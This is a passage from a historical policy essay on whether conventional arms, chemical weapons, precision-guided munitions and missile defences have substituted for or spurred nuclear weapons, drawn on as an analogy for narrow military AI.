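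Some buyers agreed, at least in public. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then prime minister of Pakistan, said in 1974 that if his country had the conventional arms it needed, "we would not hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). But Pakistan was trying to buy weapons abroad, which gave Bhutto a reason to say this, and he had been calling for a Pakistani bomb since the mid-1960s.

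American diplomats saw some truth in the idea that conventional weapons can substitute for nuclear ones. According to a declassified State Department report, written while Pakistan had a military government, the country could not afford enough modern aircraft or find reliable suppliers. "Nuclear weapons are often discussed as a substitute for conventional defense forces," the report notes, although Pakistan's military planners disliked them. If the shortage of aircraft was why Pakistanis wanted the bomb, supplying aircraft might reduce their interest in it.

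Michael Klare, an academic critic of the arms trade, attacked this reasoning in a 1983 article for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. Outside powers had sent the region 3,370 supersonic combat aircraft between 1973 and 1980. Klare pointed out that many of the aircraft on sale could carry nuclear bombs, so buying them gave a country part of what it needed for a nuclear force. He also thought that selling arms to a government with a known nuclear programme signalled that Washington didn't really mind the programme. And he expected better conventional weapons to make wars more destructive, which would give the losing side more reason to use a nuclear weapon if it had one.

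Klare's last point concerns the use of nuclear weapons. His first two concern the demand for them and imply that conventional arms can be a complement to nuclear ones, but he gave no example of a government that wanted the bomb more because it had received aircraft.

### Pakistan and the F-16

Pakistan's main fear was India, which is much larger. Pakistan lost a war with India in 1971, and its eastern half became Bangladesh as a result. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. *Influence through Arms Transfers* (Paul, 1992) traces what the United States supplied to Pakistan between 1979 and 1991 and what Pakistan did about its nuclear programme.

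The first attempts failed quickly. President Carter's government asked Pakistan to open its nuclear facilities to international inspectors, and cut off aid in April 1979 when it refused. Carter's officials also offered fifty F-5E fighters if Pakistan would accept inspections at its uranium enrichment plant. Pakistan refused again, and some of the officials then suggested offering the more advanced F-16.

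In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for sending weapons to the Afghan resistance. President Carter offered $400 million in aid in early 1980. Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, called it "peanuts". In 1981 President Reagan offered $3.2 billion in military and economic aid over about six years.

Reagan's officials made two arguments for the aid package. The first was that Carter's cut-off had made Pakistan feel less safe and more determined to get the bomb, and that better conventional forces would reverse this. The second was that Pakistan would not risk losing so much aid for the sake of a small nuclear arsenal, and that the threat of another cut-off would at least delay a test. Only the first argument treats conventional arms as a substitute for nuclear ones, since any aid that Pakistan valued enough would have provided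 the same leverage.

The United States first proposed selling Pakistan the F-5G, but Pakistan held out for the F-16, a more advanced fighter that could strike deep inside enemy territory. It got the F-16, with better electronic defences and air-to-air missiles than first offered. Staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee advised approving the sale, warning that a significant change in the number or type of aircraft would push Pakistan towards a nuclear explosion. The possibility of a Pakistani bomb had become a reason to meet Pakistan's demands. Paul calls this "reverse influence", the leverage a client gains over a supplier that needs its help.

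Meanwhile, Pakistan continued its nuclear programme. In 1984 Reagan asked Zia not to enrich uranium beyond 5 per cent, the level for civilian use. Pakistan reportedly went on to enrich it to about 90 per cent, the level needed for a weapon, and American intelligence confirmed this. Reagan still offered a second aid package in 1986, worth $4.02 billion and starting in 1987, which made Pakistan the second-largest recipient of American aid after Israel. Before Congress had considered the package, A. Q. Khan, the head of the enrichment plant, announced that Pakistan could build a nuclear weapon. Paul reads this as a message to Congress that it would have to overlook the programme if it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

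An American envoy told Zia in August 1987 that aid would end unless Pakistan allowed inspections, and Zia refused. The United States suspended aid for six weeks that autumn. Congress then approved the aid package on condition that the president declare each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Reagan released the first $480 million just after the State Department told him that Pakistan's government was probably involved in a plot to smuggle special steel and beryllium out of the United States for its weapons programme.

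Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to make the yearly declaration, which stopped both arms and economic aid. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Combat Aircraft Delivered to Pakistan*, Pakistan had by then received 40 F-16s, which can be converted to deliver nuclear bombs. Klare's warning had therefore come true in at least one respect, because the aircraft Washington supplied partly to remove Pakistan's need for a bomb also gave it a possible means of delivering one.

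On 28 May 1998, about two weeks after India tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan set off five nuclear explosions. Western governments had urged Pakistan in between to hold back. Farzana Shaikh, a specialist on Pakistan, attributes the decision to test to domestic pressure on the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif.

Paul concludes that American aid had little effect on Pakistan's effort to acquire nuclear weapons, which it pursued "relentlessly" throughout the 1980s. He allows that American influence was one reason Pakistan had not openly tested a device by the time he was writing. It is hard to credit even this restraint to the arms themselves, because Pakistan waited almost eight years after the supply stopped before it tested. However, it may have hoped during some of that time to get the aid back. Paul thinks renewed aid was one of Sharif's aims in proposing talks in 1991 on banning nuclear weapons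 from South Asia.

### Unmet need or unenforced conditions

One explanation for the failure is that the arms didn't meet Pakistan's need. Forty modern fighters could not make up for India's larger army and economy. Khan (2011), in *Minimum Deterrence*, describes Pakistan's nuclear weapons as insurance against invasion and says that India's conventional superiority makes it hard for Pakistan to promise not to use them first. (This is Feroz Hassan Khan, not the head of the enrichment plant.) After India's 1974 test, Pakistan also feared a nuclear neighbour, and no number of F-16s would remove that fear. American officials doubted that they could ever send enough arms to satisfy Pakistan, and worried that trying would make war between two heavily armed neighbours more likely.

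India was also buying arms, and in 1979 Britain agreed to sell it Jaguar strike aircraft, which could potentially carry nuclear weapons. Craig (2014) argues in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* that British arms sales to India made Pakistan more insecure, which increased its desire for the bomb. In the two-weapon model described earlier, the Jaguars were the rival's lesser weapon, and they raised Pakistan's demand for the greater one. A June report by the State Department (1981) observed that India and Pakistan each behaved as if it had no choice "except to force the other toward a nuclear weapons option".

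The other explanation is that Washington never enforced its conditions while the Afghan war lasted. Zia could see that Reagan needed him and that each American deadline passed without lasting consequences. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes senior administration officials obscuring what Pakistan was doing, because aid depended on certifying to Congress that Pakistan was not developing nuclear weapons, and an honest account would have made that impossible.

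If the arms failed to meet the need, substitution failed in this case, or at least forty aircraft were far too few. If Washington's weakness was to blame, the case is mostly about bargaining, and a firmer government might have got a better result with the same aircraft.

The two cut-offs are a poor way to decide between them, because a cut-off punishes a country and takes away its substitute at the same time. Washington enforced its conditions in 1979 and again in 1990, and Pakistan did not give up its programme either time. American officials later conceded that the first cut-off had failed. This counts against the idea that firmness alone would have worked. But after 1990 Pakistan had both a reason to give up the bomb and fewer conventional weapons to rely on if it did. The second cut-off also came too late, since Pakistan could already build a weapon and would have had to give up a capability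 it already had.

The timing is a problem for both explanations. The F-16s arrived after State Department intelligence had estimated, in the early summer of 1981, that Pakistan could probably already produce a workable device, though it still needed enriched uranium. A lesser weapon may be more likely to prevent a programme from starting than to stop one that already has scientists, factories and political backers.

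The need explanation seems the stronger one to me of the two only in the sense that it accounts for more of the record.

Pakistan continued its nuclear weapons program when American aid was generous, when Washington made threats and when the aid stopped. Nobody tried giving Pakistan enough conventional arms to match India, on conditions that Washington was willing to enforce, so the idea that such arms could substitute for nuclear weapons was never properly tested.

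### Israel and the effect of alliances

American officials also hoped that selling Israel conventional weapons would make it feel less need for nuclear ones. President Kennedy agreed to sell it Hawk anti-aircraft missiles in 1962, and President Johnson followed with Skyhawk attack aircraft in 1966 and Phantom fighters in 1968. Some officials tried to make the Phantom sale conditional on Israel's joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but Johnson did not insist. Most historians think that Israel had a usable nuclear device by 1967.

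The same two explanations apply to Israel. It feared destruction by several neighbours at once, and a few dozen aircraft could not rule that out. The United States also didn't insist on its conditions. Klare complained in 1983 that it had consistently ignored, in Israel's case, a law requiring it to suspend arms deliveries to countries that acquired enrichment technology without accepting inspections. Israel's nuclear programme was also several years old before the first Hawk missiles arrived.

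Israel and Pakistan both got American weapons without a dependable promise that the United States would fight for them. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To Arm or to Ally?*, point out that the United States armed Israel without a formal defence pact, and that Pakistan eventually lost its alliance but kept receiving arms. The pattern still held in 2015, when America's treaty allies received only 2 per cent of its foreign military financing and five countries without a treaty received over 90 per cent. The countries that receive the most arms may therefore be the ones with the most reason to want nuclear weapons, which would make arms sales look less effective at preventing proliferation than they are.

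Alliances have a better record. Debs and Monteiro divide many of their cases into "loose" and "close" allies of a great power. Six of the eight loose allies (China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea and Pakistan) built nuclear weapons. Of the four close allies (Japan, South Korea, West Germany and France), only France did. They chose these cases for study, so the proportions don't show how often alliances work in general.

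South Korea is probably the clearest example of restraint. In the mid-1970s it dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States, which had troops in the country, objected. South Korea had much more to lose than a delivery of aircraft. But it was also protected by American nuclear weapons, so it had not accepted weaker weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones.

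### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

Chemical and biological weapons provide more cases. In the 1980s, American officials repeatedly warned that poor countries were acquiring them as a cheap replacement for nuclear weapons, a "poor man's atomic bomb". If the officials were right, a country that already had chemical weapons should have had less reason to seek nuclear ones.

In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, Horowitz and Narang (2014) ran the first statistical test of whether chemical and biological weapons substitute for nuclear ones. (Michael Horowitz later argued for putting the adoption of AI ahead of AGI.) They found that states seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons tended to seek the other two as well, so the weapons were complements at that stage. But states that had acquired nuclear weapons became less interested in the other two and sometimes gave them up.

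Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, obtained Horowitz and Narang's data and code, reprinted their results and then repeated the test with his own data. The original dataset has more than 7,000 entries, one for each country in each year from 1945 to 2000, and covers up to 187 countries. Each entry records whether the country was seeking or already had each class of weapon. Horowitz and Narang used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country that has not yet sought a weapon will start seeking it in a given year, and how that chance varies with the country's circumstances.

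The results are hazard ratios, where 2 means that the yearly chance doubles and 0.5 means that it halves. Horowitz and Narang found that countries with chemical weapons were 38 times as likely as other countries to start seeking nuclear weapons in any given year. The ratio fell to 23 after they controlled for wealth, alliances, treaties, domestic unrest and the number of land borders. Having nuclear weapons seemed to reduce the chance of starting to seek chemical or biological weapons almost to zero.

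### Poor Toulabi's objections

Poor Toulabi thinks Horowitz and Narang's data greatly exaggerate how many countries had chemical and biological weapons. They counted 33 states that had sought chemical weapons and 31 that had possessed them. He found 17 and 18, even though his data cover ten more years. For biological weapons, they counted 16 states that had sought them and 11 that had possessed them, while he found 10 and 6.

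He traces much of the difference to vague definitions and to American government allegations that other publications had repeated until they looked like established facts. Horowitz and Narang recorded Afghanistan as seeking chemical weapons, for example, when the main allegation was that it had let Soviet forces use them there. They recorded Iraq as having chemical weapons until 2000, although the American team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, whose report was one of their sources, found that it had destroyed its stockpile in 1991. For several countries, they relied mainly on a list whose compilers had warned readers not to treat it as authoritative. The file they used for the calculations also differed from their published tables and left out some countries' programmes.

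His most important objection is to the finding that nuclear weapons satisfy the demand for other weapons. A country that already has chemical weapons can't start seeking them, so the model excludes it from that part of the analysis. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear power already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb. Hardly any nuclear powers could therefore have started seeking them, which looks like a lack of interest in the model's results. Many of these countries kept their chemical weapons for years after getting nuclear ones.

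The table compares the main hazard ratios. The figures in brackets allow for the other characteristics of each country.

| Comparison | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with chemical weapons starting to seek nuclear ones | 38.2 (22.9) | 27.7 (14.2) |
| Countries seeking chemical weapons starting to seek nuclear ones | 19.9 (13.2) | 6.0 (3.8) |
| Countries seeking nuclear weapons starting to seek chemical ones | 8.0 (4.8) | 3.1 (3.0), not significant |
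| Countries with nuclear weapons starting to seek chemical ones | Almost 0 (almost 0) | 2.4 (1.4), not significant |
| Countries with nuclear weapons starting to seek biological ones | Almost 0 (almost 0) | 0.8 (2.0), not significant |

Poor Toulabi concludes that states do not treat chemical and biological weapons as a replacement for nuclear ones. His results remove the earlier evidence for substitution but don't rule it out, because very few countries have ever sought chemical or biological weapons and the estimates are therefore imprecise. The ratio for nuclear powers starting to seek chemical weapons is 2.4, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 9. A ratio of 0.6 would mean that having nuclear weapons reduced their interest by more than a third.

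### What the numbers imply for a lesser weapon

The disputed finding matters less for narrow military AI than it might seem, because it concerns whether having a more powerful weapon reduces demand for a weaker one, and the claim about narrow AI depends on the reverse. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because officials thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack, although public opinion and the prospect of an international ban also played a part. That decision is not evidence of whether a country with only biological weapons would still have wanted nuclear ones. The Soviet Union, also a nuclear power, did not reason the same way, and its biological programme employed 65,000 people at its peak.

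The first row of the table is the most relevant because it covers countries that had the lesser weapon first. If chemical weapons had reduced demand for nuclear ones, and the countries had not otherwise differed, the ratio would have been below 1. It is far above 1 in both datasets. Poor Toulabi's corrections reduce it only from 38 to 28, or from 23 to 14 when the other characteristics are included.

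Even so, the ratio doesn't show that chemical weapons make leaders want nuclear ones. A country with dangerous enemies has a reason to acquire both. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 200 countries face a serious threat. Of the 160 safe countries, 10 have chemical weapons and none seeks nuclear ones. Of the 40 threatened countries, 20 have chemical weapons, and 8 of those seek nuclear ones, compared with 10 of the 20 without chemical weapons. In this example, chemical weapons reduce threatened countries' demand for nuclear ones by a fifth, even though 8 of the 30 countries with chemical weapons seek nuclear ones, compared with 10 of the 170 without.

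An observer who did not know which countries were under threat would see that 8 of the 30 countries with chemical weapons (27 per cent) wanted nuclear ones, compared with 10 of the other 170 (6 per cent). Countries with chemical weapons would seem about four and a half times as likely to want nuclear weapons, even though having chemical weapons made them want nuclear weapons less.

Both studies allowed for threats only crudely, measuring a country's security by how many land borders it had and whether it had a nuclear-armed ally. A count of borders treats Pakistan's border with India the same as a border between two friendly countries. Poor Toulabi also notes that leaders respond to the threats they perceive, which no such count can capture. A chemical industry, or a willingness to break international norms, could likewise lead a country towards both kinds of weapon.

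The weapons were often meant for different purposes, too. Rhodesia and South Africa made poisons for assassinations and for use against guerrillas. A nuclear weapon would have been useless for either, and the poisons could hardly have satisfied a desire for nuclear deterrence. Poor Toulabi finds that only the American and Soviet biological programmes had both the aim and the means to kill on a nuclear scale. Most of the cases in the data are therefore weak tests of substitution, just as a drone built to find tanks would be a weak test of whether a government still wanted AGI.

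Iraq pursued nuclear weapons even though it had chemical weapons that worked. It used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in the 1980s, at first to hold off Iran's larger army, while keeping a nuclear programme with several thousand staff. It also started a much smaller biological programme, which Iraqi officials later described as a "stopgap measure because of the long lead-time" for a nuclear weapon. Iraq's nuclear programme ended only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations inspectors dismantled it.

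## Precision-guided weapons and NATO's nuclear arsenal

The United States had about 7,300 nuclear weapons in Europe in 1971 and has roughly 100 there now. Over the same half-century, its armed forces learned to destroy a bridge or a tank with one or two guided weapons. This may be the best historical case of a less powerful weapon replacing a more powerful one. Unlike Pakistan in the 1980s, the United States already had nuclear weapons and could give some up as its conventional weapons improved.

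Most of the 7,300 were tactical (or nonstrategic) weapons, the battlefield kind that the General Advisory Committee had called for in 1949. NATO relied on them to make up for the larger tank forces of the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies.

### Accuracy in place of explosive power

Guidance can replace explosive power because blast weakens quickly with distance. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a weapon that lands a tenth as far from its target needs only a thousandth of the explosive to produce the same peak pressure there. For example, one ton of TNT landing 10 metres from a bunker produces about the same peak pressure at the bunker as a nuclear warhead equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT landing 100 metres away.

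The Vietnam War provided early evidence of how effective precision-guided weapons could be. In May 1972, two American aircraft with laser-guided bombs disabled the Paul Doumer Bridge in Hanoi. Pilots had already dropped about 1,500 unguided bombs on it in some 200 flights without putting it out of use for long.

Replacing nuclear weapons with precision-guided ones works best for a single target in a known place. A column of tanks moves and spreads out over kilometres, and a nuclear warhead can destroy much of it even if the attacker knows only roughly where it is. To replace nuclear weapons against tanks, NATO also needed a way to find and track the tanks far behind the front.

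### Assault Breaker

According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, the Soviet army planned to attack in waves, or echelons, with the second and third exploiting any gap that the first opened in NATO's defences. NATO could have used tactical nuclear weapons against them, but by the mid-1970s many American planners had lost faith in that option. The Soviet Union had built so many long-range missiles that a nuclear battle in Germany might lead to strikes on American cities. European governments also seemed unlikely to authorise nuclear strikes before Soviet tanks broke through.

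In 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, set up the Assault Breaker programme under DARPA, its agency for advanced technology. GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, lays out the planned sequence:

1. An aircraft flying behind NATO's front line searches enemy territory with radar and sends the data to a ground station.
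2. Analysts there pick out likely targets, and a commander decides which to attack.
3. The army or air force launches a missile, while the radar follows both the missile and the tanks and corrects the missile's course.
4. Over the tanks, the missile releases submunitions, small weapons that each find a vehicle and attack it.

The submunitions searched for tanks with their own sensors and needed no further instructions, so they were close predecessors of today's narrow military AI. Pentagon officials believed the system could destroy enough vehicles in a few hours to stop the reinforcements from exploiting a breakthrough. They made a preliminary estimate that covering the two American corps fronts in NATO would cost $5.3 billion.

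The GAO was more cautious. The test radar could not tell tanks from less valuable vehicles, and an army study had described the planned test conditions as benign. Submunitions with one type of radar seeker failed their flight tests in 1980. The army and air force also had other priorities, and neither wanted to depend on the other for half of a weapon. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme with laying the groundwork for several later systems, including the JSTARS radar aircraft. But JSTARS and the army's new long-range missile, ATACMS, were not used in combat until the 1991 Gulf War, and the self-guided submunitions took even longer.

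General Donn Starry's reasoning about neutron bombs is a small but clear example of substitution. Starry, who ran the army's training and doctrine command, heard briefings on stopping Soviet tanks with these bombs, nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation. He doubted that NATO would use nuclear weapons early in a war, and concluded that the new delivery systems were accurate enough to stop the tanks with conventional warheads.

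Starry had doubts about nuclear weapons before he became interested in the alternative. American planners likewise wanted precision weapons partly because they already thought tactical nuclear weapons were nearly unusable. The army still planned to have both. It wanted to replace the nuclear-armed Lance with a missile that would have nuclear warheads as well as Assault Breaker's submunitions.

### Why the American arsenal shrank

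The table shows how many nuclear weapons the United States had in Europe. The figures up to 2007 are from Kristensen's *United States Removes Nuclear Weapons From German Base, Documents Indicate*, and the last is from *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). All are estimates, because NATO doesn't publish the numbers.

| Year | Weapons | Main events since the previous figure |
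|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 7,300 | Peak |
| 1990 | 4,000 | NATO decisions to withdraw warheads (1979 and 1983); treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) |
| 1992 | 700 | End of the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union; President Bush's withdrawals |
| 1994 | 480 | Completion of the withdrawals |
| 2007 | 350 | Greece leaves the nuclear mission; withdrawals from German bases |
| 2025 | 100–120 | Further withdrawals |

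The arsenal fell by 3,300 weapons in the 19 years after 1971 and by another 3,300 in the two years after 1990. Precision weapons can explain little of the second fall. They did well in the Gulf War, but they didn't improve nearly fast enough between 1990 and 1992 to replace four-fifths of the nuclear weapons in Europe. What did change in those years was that the Warsaw Pact disappeared. Nuclear artillery shells in West Germany, most of which would have landed on Germans, Poles or Czechs, had been there to stop an invasion that nobody now expected.

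Treaties account for a fairly small part of the reduction. The 1987 treaty removed a few hundred American missiles from Europe, but no treaty has ever covered the shorter-range weapons that made up most of the arsenal. President George H. W. Bush announced the largest withdrawal in September 1991, saying that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons without waiting for an agreement. A coup had failed in Moscow a month earlier, and the decision owed a good deal to his government's worry about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Bush also hoped that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would make similar cuts, and Gorbachev soon promised to.

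In 2007, Kristensen described theft, not enemy attack, as the main threat at Büchel, the last German base believed to hold nuclear bombs. He attributed the slow reductions after 1994 mainly to base closures rather than arms control.

The years after 1994 also provide evidence that precision weapons were not the main cause of the cuts. American conventional bombs became far more accurate and cheaper to guide, and by 1999 aircraft were using satellite guidance to hit targets through cloud over Kosovo. Yet President Clinton authorised 480 nuclear bombs in late 2000, the same number as in 1994. If accuracy had been driving the cuts, the nuclear arsenal should have kept shrinking quickly. In 2007, NATO ministers were still calling the nuclear bombs an essential political link between Europe and North America, which more accurate conventional bombs can't provide.

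The best direct evidence for substitution is in the Pentagon's 2010 *Nuclear Posture Review*, quoted in *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (Leah and Lowther, 2017). The review credits "unrivaled" American conventional forces and better missile defences with allowing "significantly lower nuclear force levels", but the same sentence also credits the easing of Cold War rivalries. The review came 18 years after the biggest cuts, so it may partly be a justification after the fact.

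Precision weapons probably made the cuts to NATO's nuclear arsenal easier to accept and harder to reverse, while the end of the Cold War determined when most of the cuts happened. The American case gives some support to the claim that fielding narrower weapons reduces a country's own demand for more powerful ones. American leaders came to see less military need for tactical nuclear weapons, partly because conventional weapons had improved.

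Better guidance can let a conventional bomb replace a nuclear one, but it has also benefited nuclear weapons. The nuclear bombs now in Europe are B61-12s, a new version of an older bomb with added guidance that can make it more effective.

### Ogarkov's answer

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, took the new American weapons seriously. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces the development of his views through his articles and books. In May 1984, Ogarkov told *Red Star*, the armed forces' newspaper, that rapid progress was making conventional weapons "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". He and other Soviet commanders wrote about "reconnaissance-strike complexes", their term for systems like Assault Breaker that connect sensors to long-range precision weapons.

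Ogarkov wanted the Soviet Union to respond by developing advanced conventional weapons of its own and reorganising its forces to use them, rather than asking for more nuclear weapons. Both sides already had so many, he argued, that either could devastate the other even after suffering a first strike, so only "suicides" would gamble on one. He dismissed the idea of keeping a nuclear war limited as fantasy. He thought a conventional war might escalate to a nuclear one but didn't have to.

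The American weapons can't have started this change in Soviet thinking. FitzGerald dates the Soviet decision to prepare for a purely conventional war to 1977, the year before Assault Breaker began, and links it to the nuclear stalemate. She relies on published writings, some of which were propaganda. Soviet commanders also did not all agree in public, and Marshal Viktor Kulikov wrote in 1984 that a new world war would end in nuclear catastrophe whatever weapons it began with. Still, the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and its most prominent soldier wanted to compete in less powerful, conventional weapons.

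Supporters of fielding narrow military AI would hope for roughly this from a rival. But Ogarkov's plan required advanced electronics and a lot of money, and the Soviet Union was short of both.

### Russia after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had neither its large conventional army nor guided weapons to match the American ones. Its official policy then moved towards nuclear weapons, though not steadily:

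| Year | Russian policy on using nuclear weapons first |
|---|---|
| 1982 | The Soviet Union promises never to do so |
| 1993 | Russia drops the promise |
| 2000 | Possible against a large conventional attack in situations critical to national security |
| 2010 | Possible against a conventional attack that threatens the existence of the state |
| 2020 | Keeps the 2010 condition |
| 2024 | Possible against a conventional attack that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity |

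Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, think the 2024 wording may have lowered the threshold for nuclear use, but they can't tell whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans. Much of Russia's nuclear talk during the war in Ukraine seems intended to keep NATO from intervening.

Russian leaders also worry about conventional attacks on their nuclear forces. A conventional missile that lands within a few metres of its target can wreck a radar, a command post or a mobile launcher. An attacker might be more willing to use such missiles than nuclear ones, and could then try to shoot down whatever Russia fired back. The 2024 policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear forces, whatever weapons the attacker uses. It also allows one if Russia receives reliable warning of a massive launch of aircraft,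 cruise missiles or drones across its border. In 2023 Ukraine repeatedly made smaller drone attacks on the Shaykovka bomber base, which is about four kilometres from a nuclear storage site.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* provides the most direct evidence about demand. Russia has refused to negotiate limits on its nonstrategic nuclear weapons, which it describes as an offset to the conventional superiority of the United States and NATO. By Russia's account, then, the rival-demand version of the claim fails, because the conventional strength that helped the United States give up tactical nuclear weapons gave Russia a reason to keep its own. In the two-weapon model described earlier, this corresponds to a positive m, the fear term for a rival's lesser weapon.

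Precision weapons are only part of that conventional superiority. NATO has also expanded eastwards, and Russia's army performed much worse in Ukraine than experts had expected. Kristensen and colleagues also attribute Russia's nuclear modernisation to a desire for parity with the United States, national prestige and a fear of American missile defences.

The Russian arsenal also complicates the argument, because it has shrunk while its role in official policy has grown. The American government put Russia's nonstrategic warheads at 2,000 to 4,000 about 15 years ago and now puts them at no more than 2,000. Independent estimates have also fallen, from 3,700–5,400 in Kristensen's *New Article* (2011) to about 1,794 in 2026. American commanders predicted a significant increase around 2020, but it hasn't happened. The Russian navy has replaced some of its old nuclear weapons with advanced conventional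 ones, so Russia may be making the same substitution where it has good enough missiles. Russia's newer Kalibr cruise missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead.

Russia's reliance on nuclear weapons has therefore increased mainly in its policy, its threats and its refusal to give up its remaining warheads. It might have cut its arsenal more deeply without NATO's conventional advantage, but there is no way to measure this.

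The two arsenals in Europe are now very unequal. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts the American total at about 100 bombs as of February, or about 120 if new bombs have reached Lakenheath in England, as Kristensen and colleagues suspect. Russia's 1,794 nonstrategic warheads include those in Asia and those for air and missile defence. Most are probably in about a dozen large central depots, and there is no reliable public count of those west of the Urals. Russia has also nearly finished a storage site in Belarus, though it may not have sent any warheads there.

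After decades of reductions, NATO and Russia are again giving nuclear weapons a larger role. Britain plans to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, and NATO is modernising its bases. NATO's interest in nuclear weapons revived after its relations with Russia worsened, even though American precision weapons are better than ever.

### China

China had more reason than Russia to fear a conventional first strike, because it had far fewer nuclear weapons. In 2007 the 350 American nuclear bombs in Europe outnumbered China's entire arsenal. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and Chinese strategists have debated whether the promise should still hold if an enemy attacked their nuclear missiles with conventional ones.

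A country with this fear could make its missiles harder to find, or build so many that some would survive. China has done some of both. By June 2026 it had about 620 warheads, according to The Washington Times (2026), and was expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in the north and was completing 30 more silos in mountains further east.

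China may be expanding its nuclear arsenal because it fears precision weapons, but other explanations fit equally well. A larger arsenal would help China survive an American nuclear strike, overcome missile defences, deter American intervention over Taiwan or claim equal status with the United States and Russia. Leah and Lowther argue that American conventional superiority makes nuclear escalation attractive to both Russia and China, but nearly all their evidence concerns Russia. Russia turned to nuclear weapons in the 1990s because it couldn't afford the conventional alternative. That doesn't explain China's expansion, since China has large and growing conventional missile forces.

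## Limited missile defences, from Safeguard to Iron Dome

Missile defence should be the easiest case for the claim that fielding narrow military AI early reduces pressure to build more powerful systems. Interceptors can't take territory, and in the earlier worked example, defensive systems gave both states a reason to stop building something stronger.

A missile defence can affect both the pressure on leaders to go to war, for example by invading the place that rockets are coming from, and the pressure to build stronger weapons. The claim about narrow military AI concerns the pressure to build. A government that sees no need to invade this month may still be ordering better missiles for next year, so evidence about war doesn't settle the question about weapons, though people often use it that way.

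### Sentinel, Safeguard and the defence of Moscow

In the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union began deploying an anti-missile system around Moscow, known in the West as Galosh. Interceptors at the time carried nuclear warheads designed to explode near incoming missiles. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff and their allies in Congress wanted a similar system. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) traces the debate through declassified papers. In October 1965, a panel of presidential science advisers warned that a nationwide defence would encourage the Soviet Union to add missiles and develop decoys. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, broadly agreed, and the plan lost momentum.

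McNamara gave in to political pressure in September 1967 and announced a missile defence, in a speech that also explained at length why such defences were destabilising. The system, later called Sentinel, was a light defence against the few missiles that China might soon have. Denis Healey, the British defence minister, privately objected that it could still worsen the arms race with Moscow, but McNamara thought a defence aimed at China would not. President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard in 1969. Congress funded only a few sites, to protect American Minuteman missile silos.

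Safeguard seemed unlikely to provide much protection. Its contractors believed its radars couldn't tell warheads from decoys, and Pentagon analysts worried that an all-out attack would leave only a handful of Minuteman missiles. Even so, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, warned in November 1969 that a thin defence "could evolve into a system facilitating a first strike".

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them two defended sites. They reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The US Army declared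 its site in North Dakota fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

### Did the defences cause the new warheads?

Meanwhile, the United States had developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. MIRVs are a cheap way to overwhelm a defence. If each interceptor destroys one warhead, 100 interceptors can stop 100 single-warhead missiles but only 33 that carry three warheads each.

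The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, on the Minuteman III, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. The figures below come from Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) and Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016). The first two rows cover only land-based intercontinental missiles.

| Force | Before MIRVs | After MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | 1,054 warheads (1967) | About 2,200 warheads (mid-1970s) |
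| Soviet land-based missiles | 1,254 warheads, leaving out older missiles (1970) | More than 3,000 on MIRVed missiles alone (1978–79) |
| All American strategic warheads and bombs | Almost 5,000 (1967) | More than 10,000 (end of the Cold War) |

American officials often justified MIRVs by pointing to Soviet defences. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, has collected their statements. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress in 1969 that the United States had to prepare for Galosh to spread to other cities. In 1974, a senator asked Defense Secretary James Schlesinger whether the country would need MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defences. Schlesinger replied, "We would not deploy it in the absence of ABM." But the ABM Treaty had already capped those defences, and the United States was still deploying MIRVs. Schlesinger said this was because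 Moscow might break the treaty.

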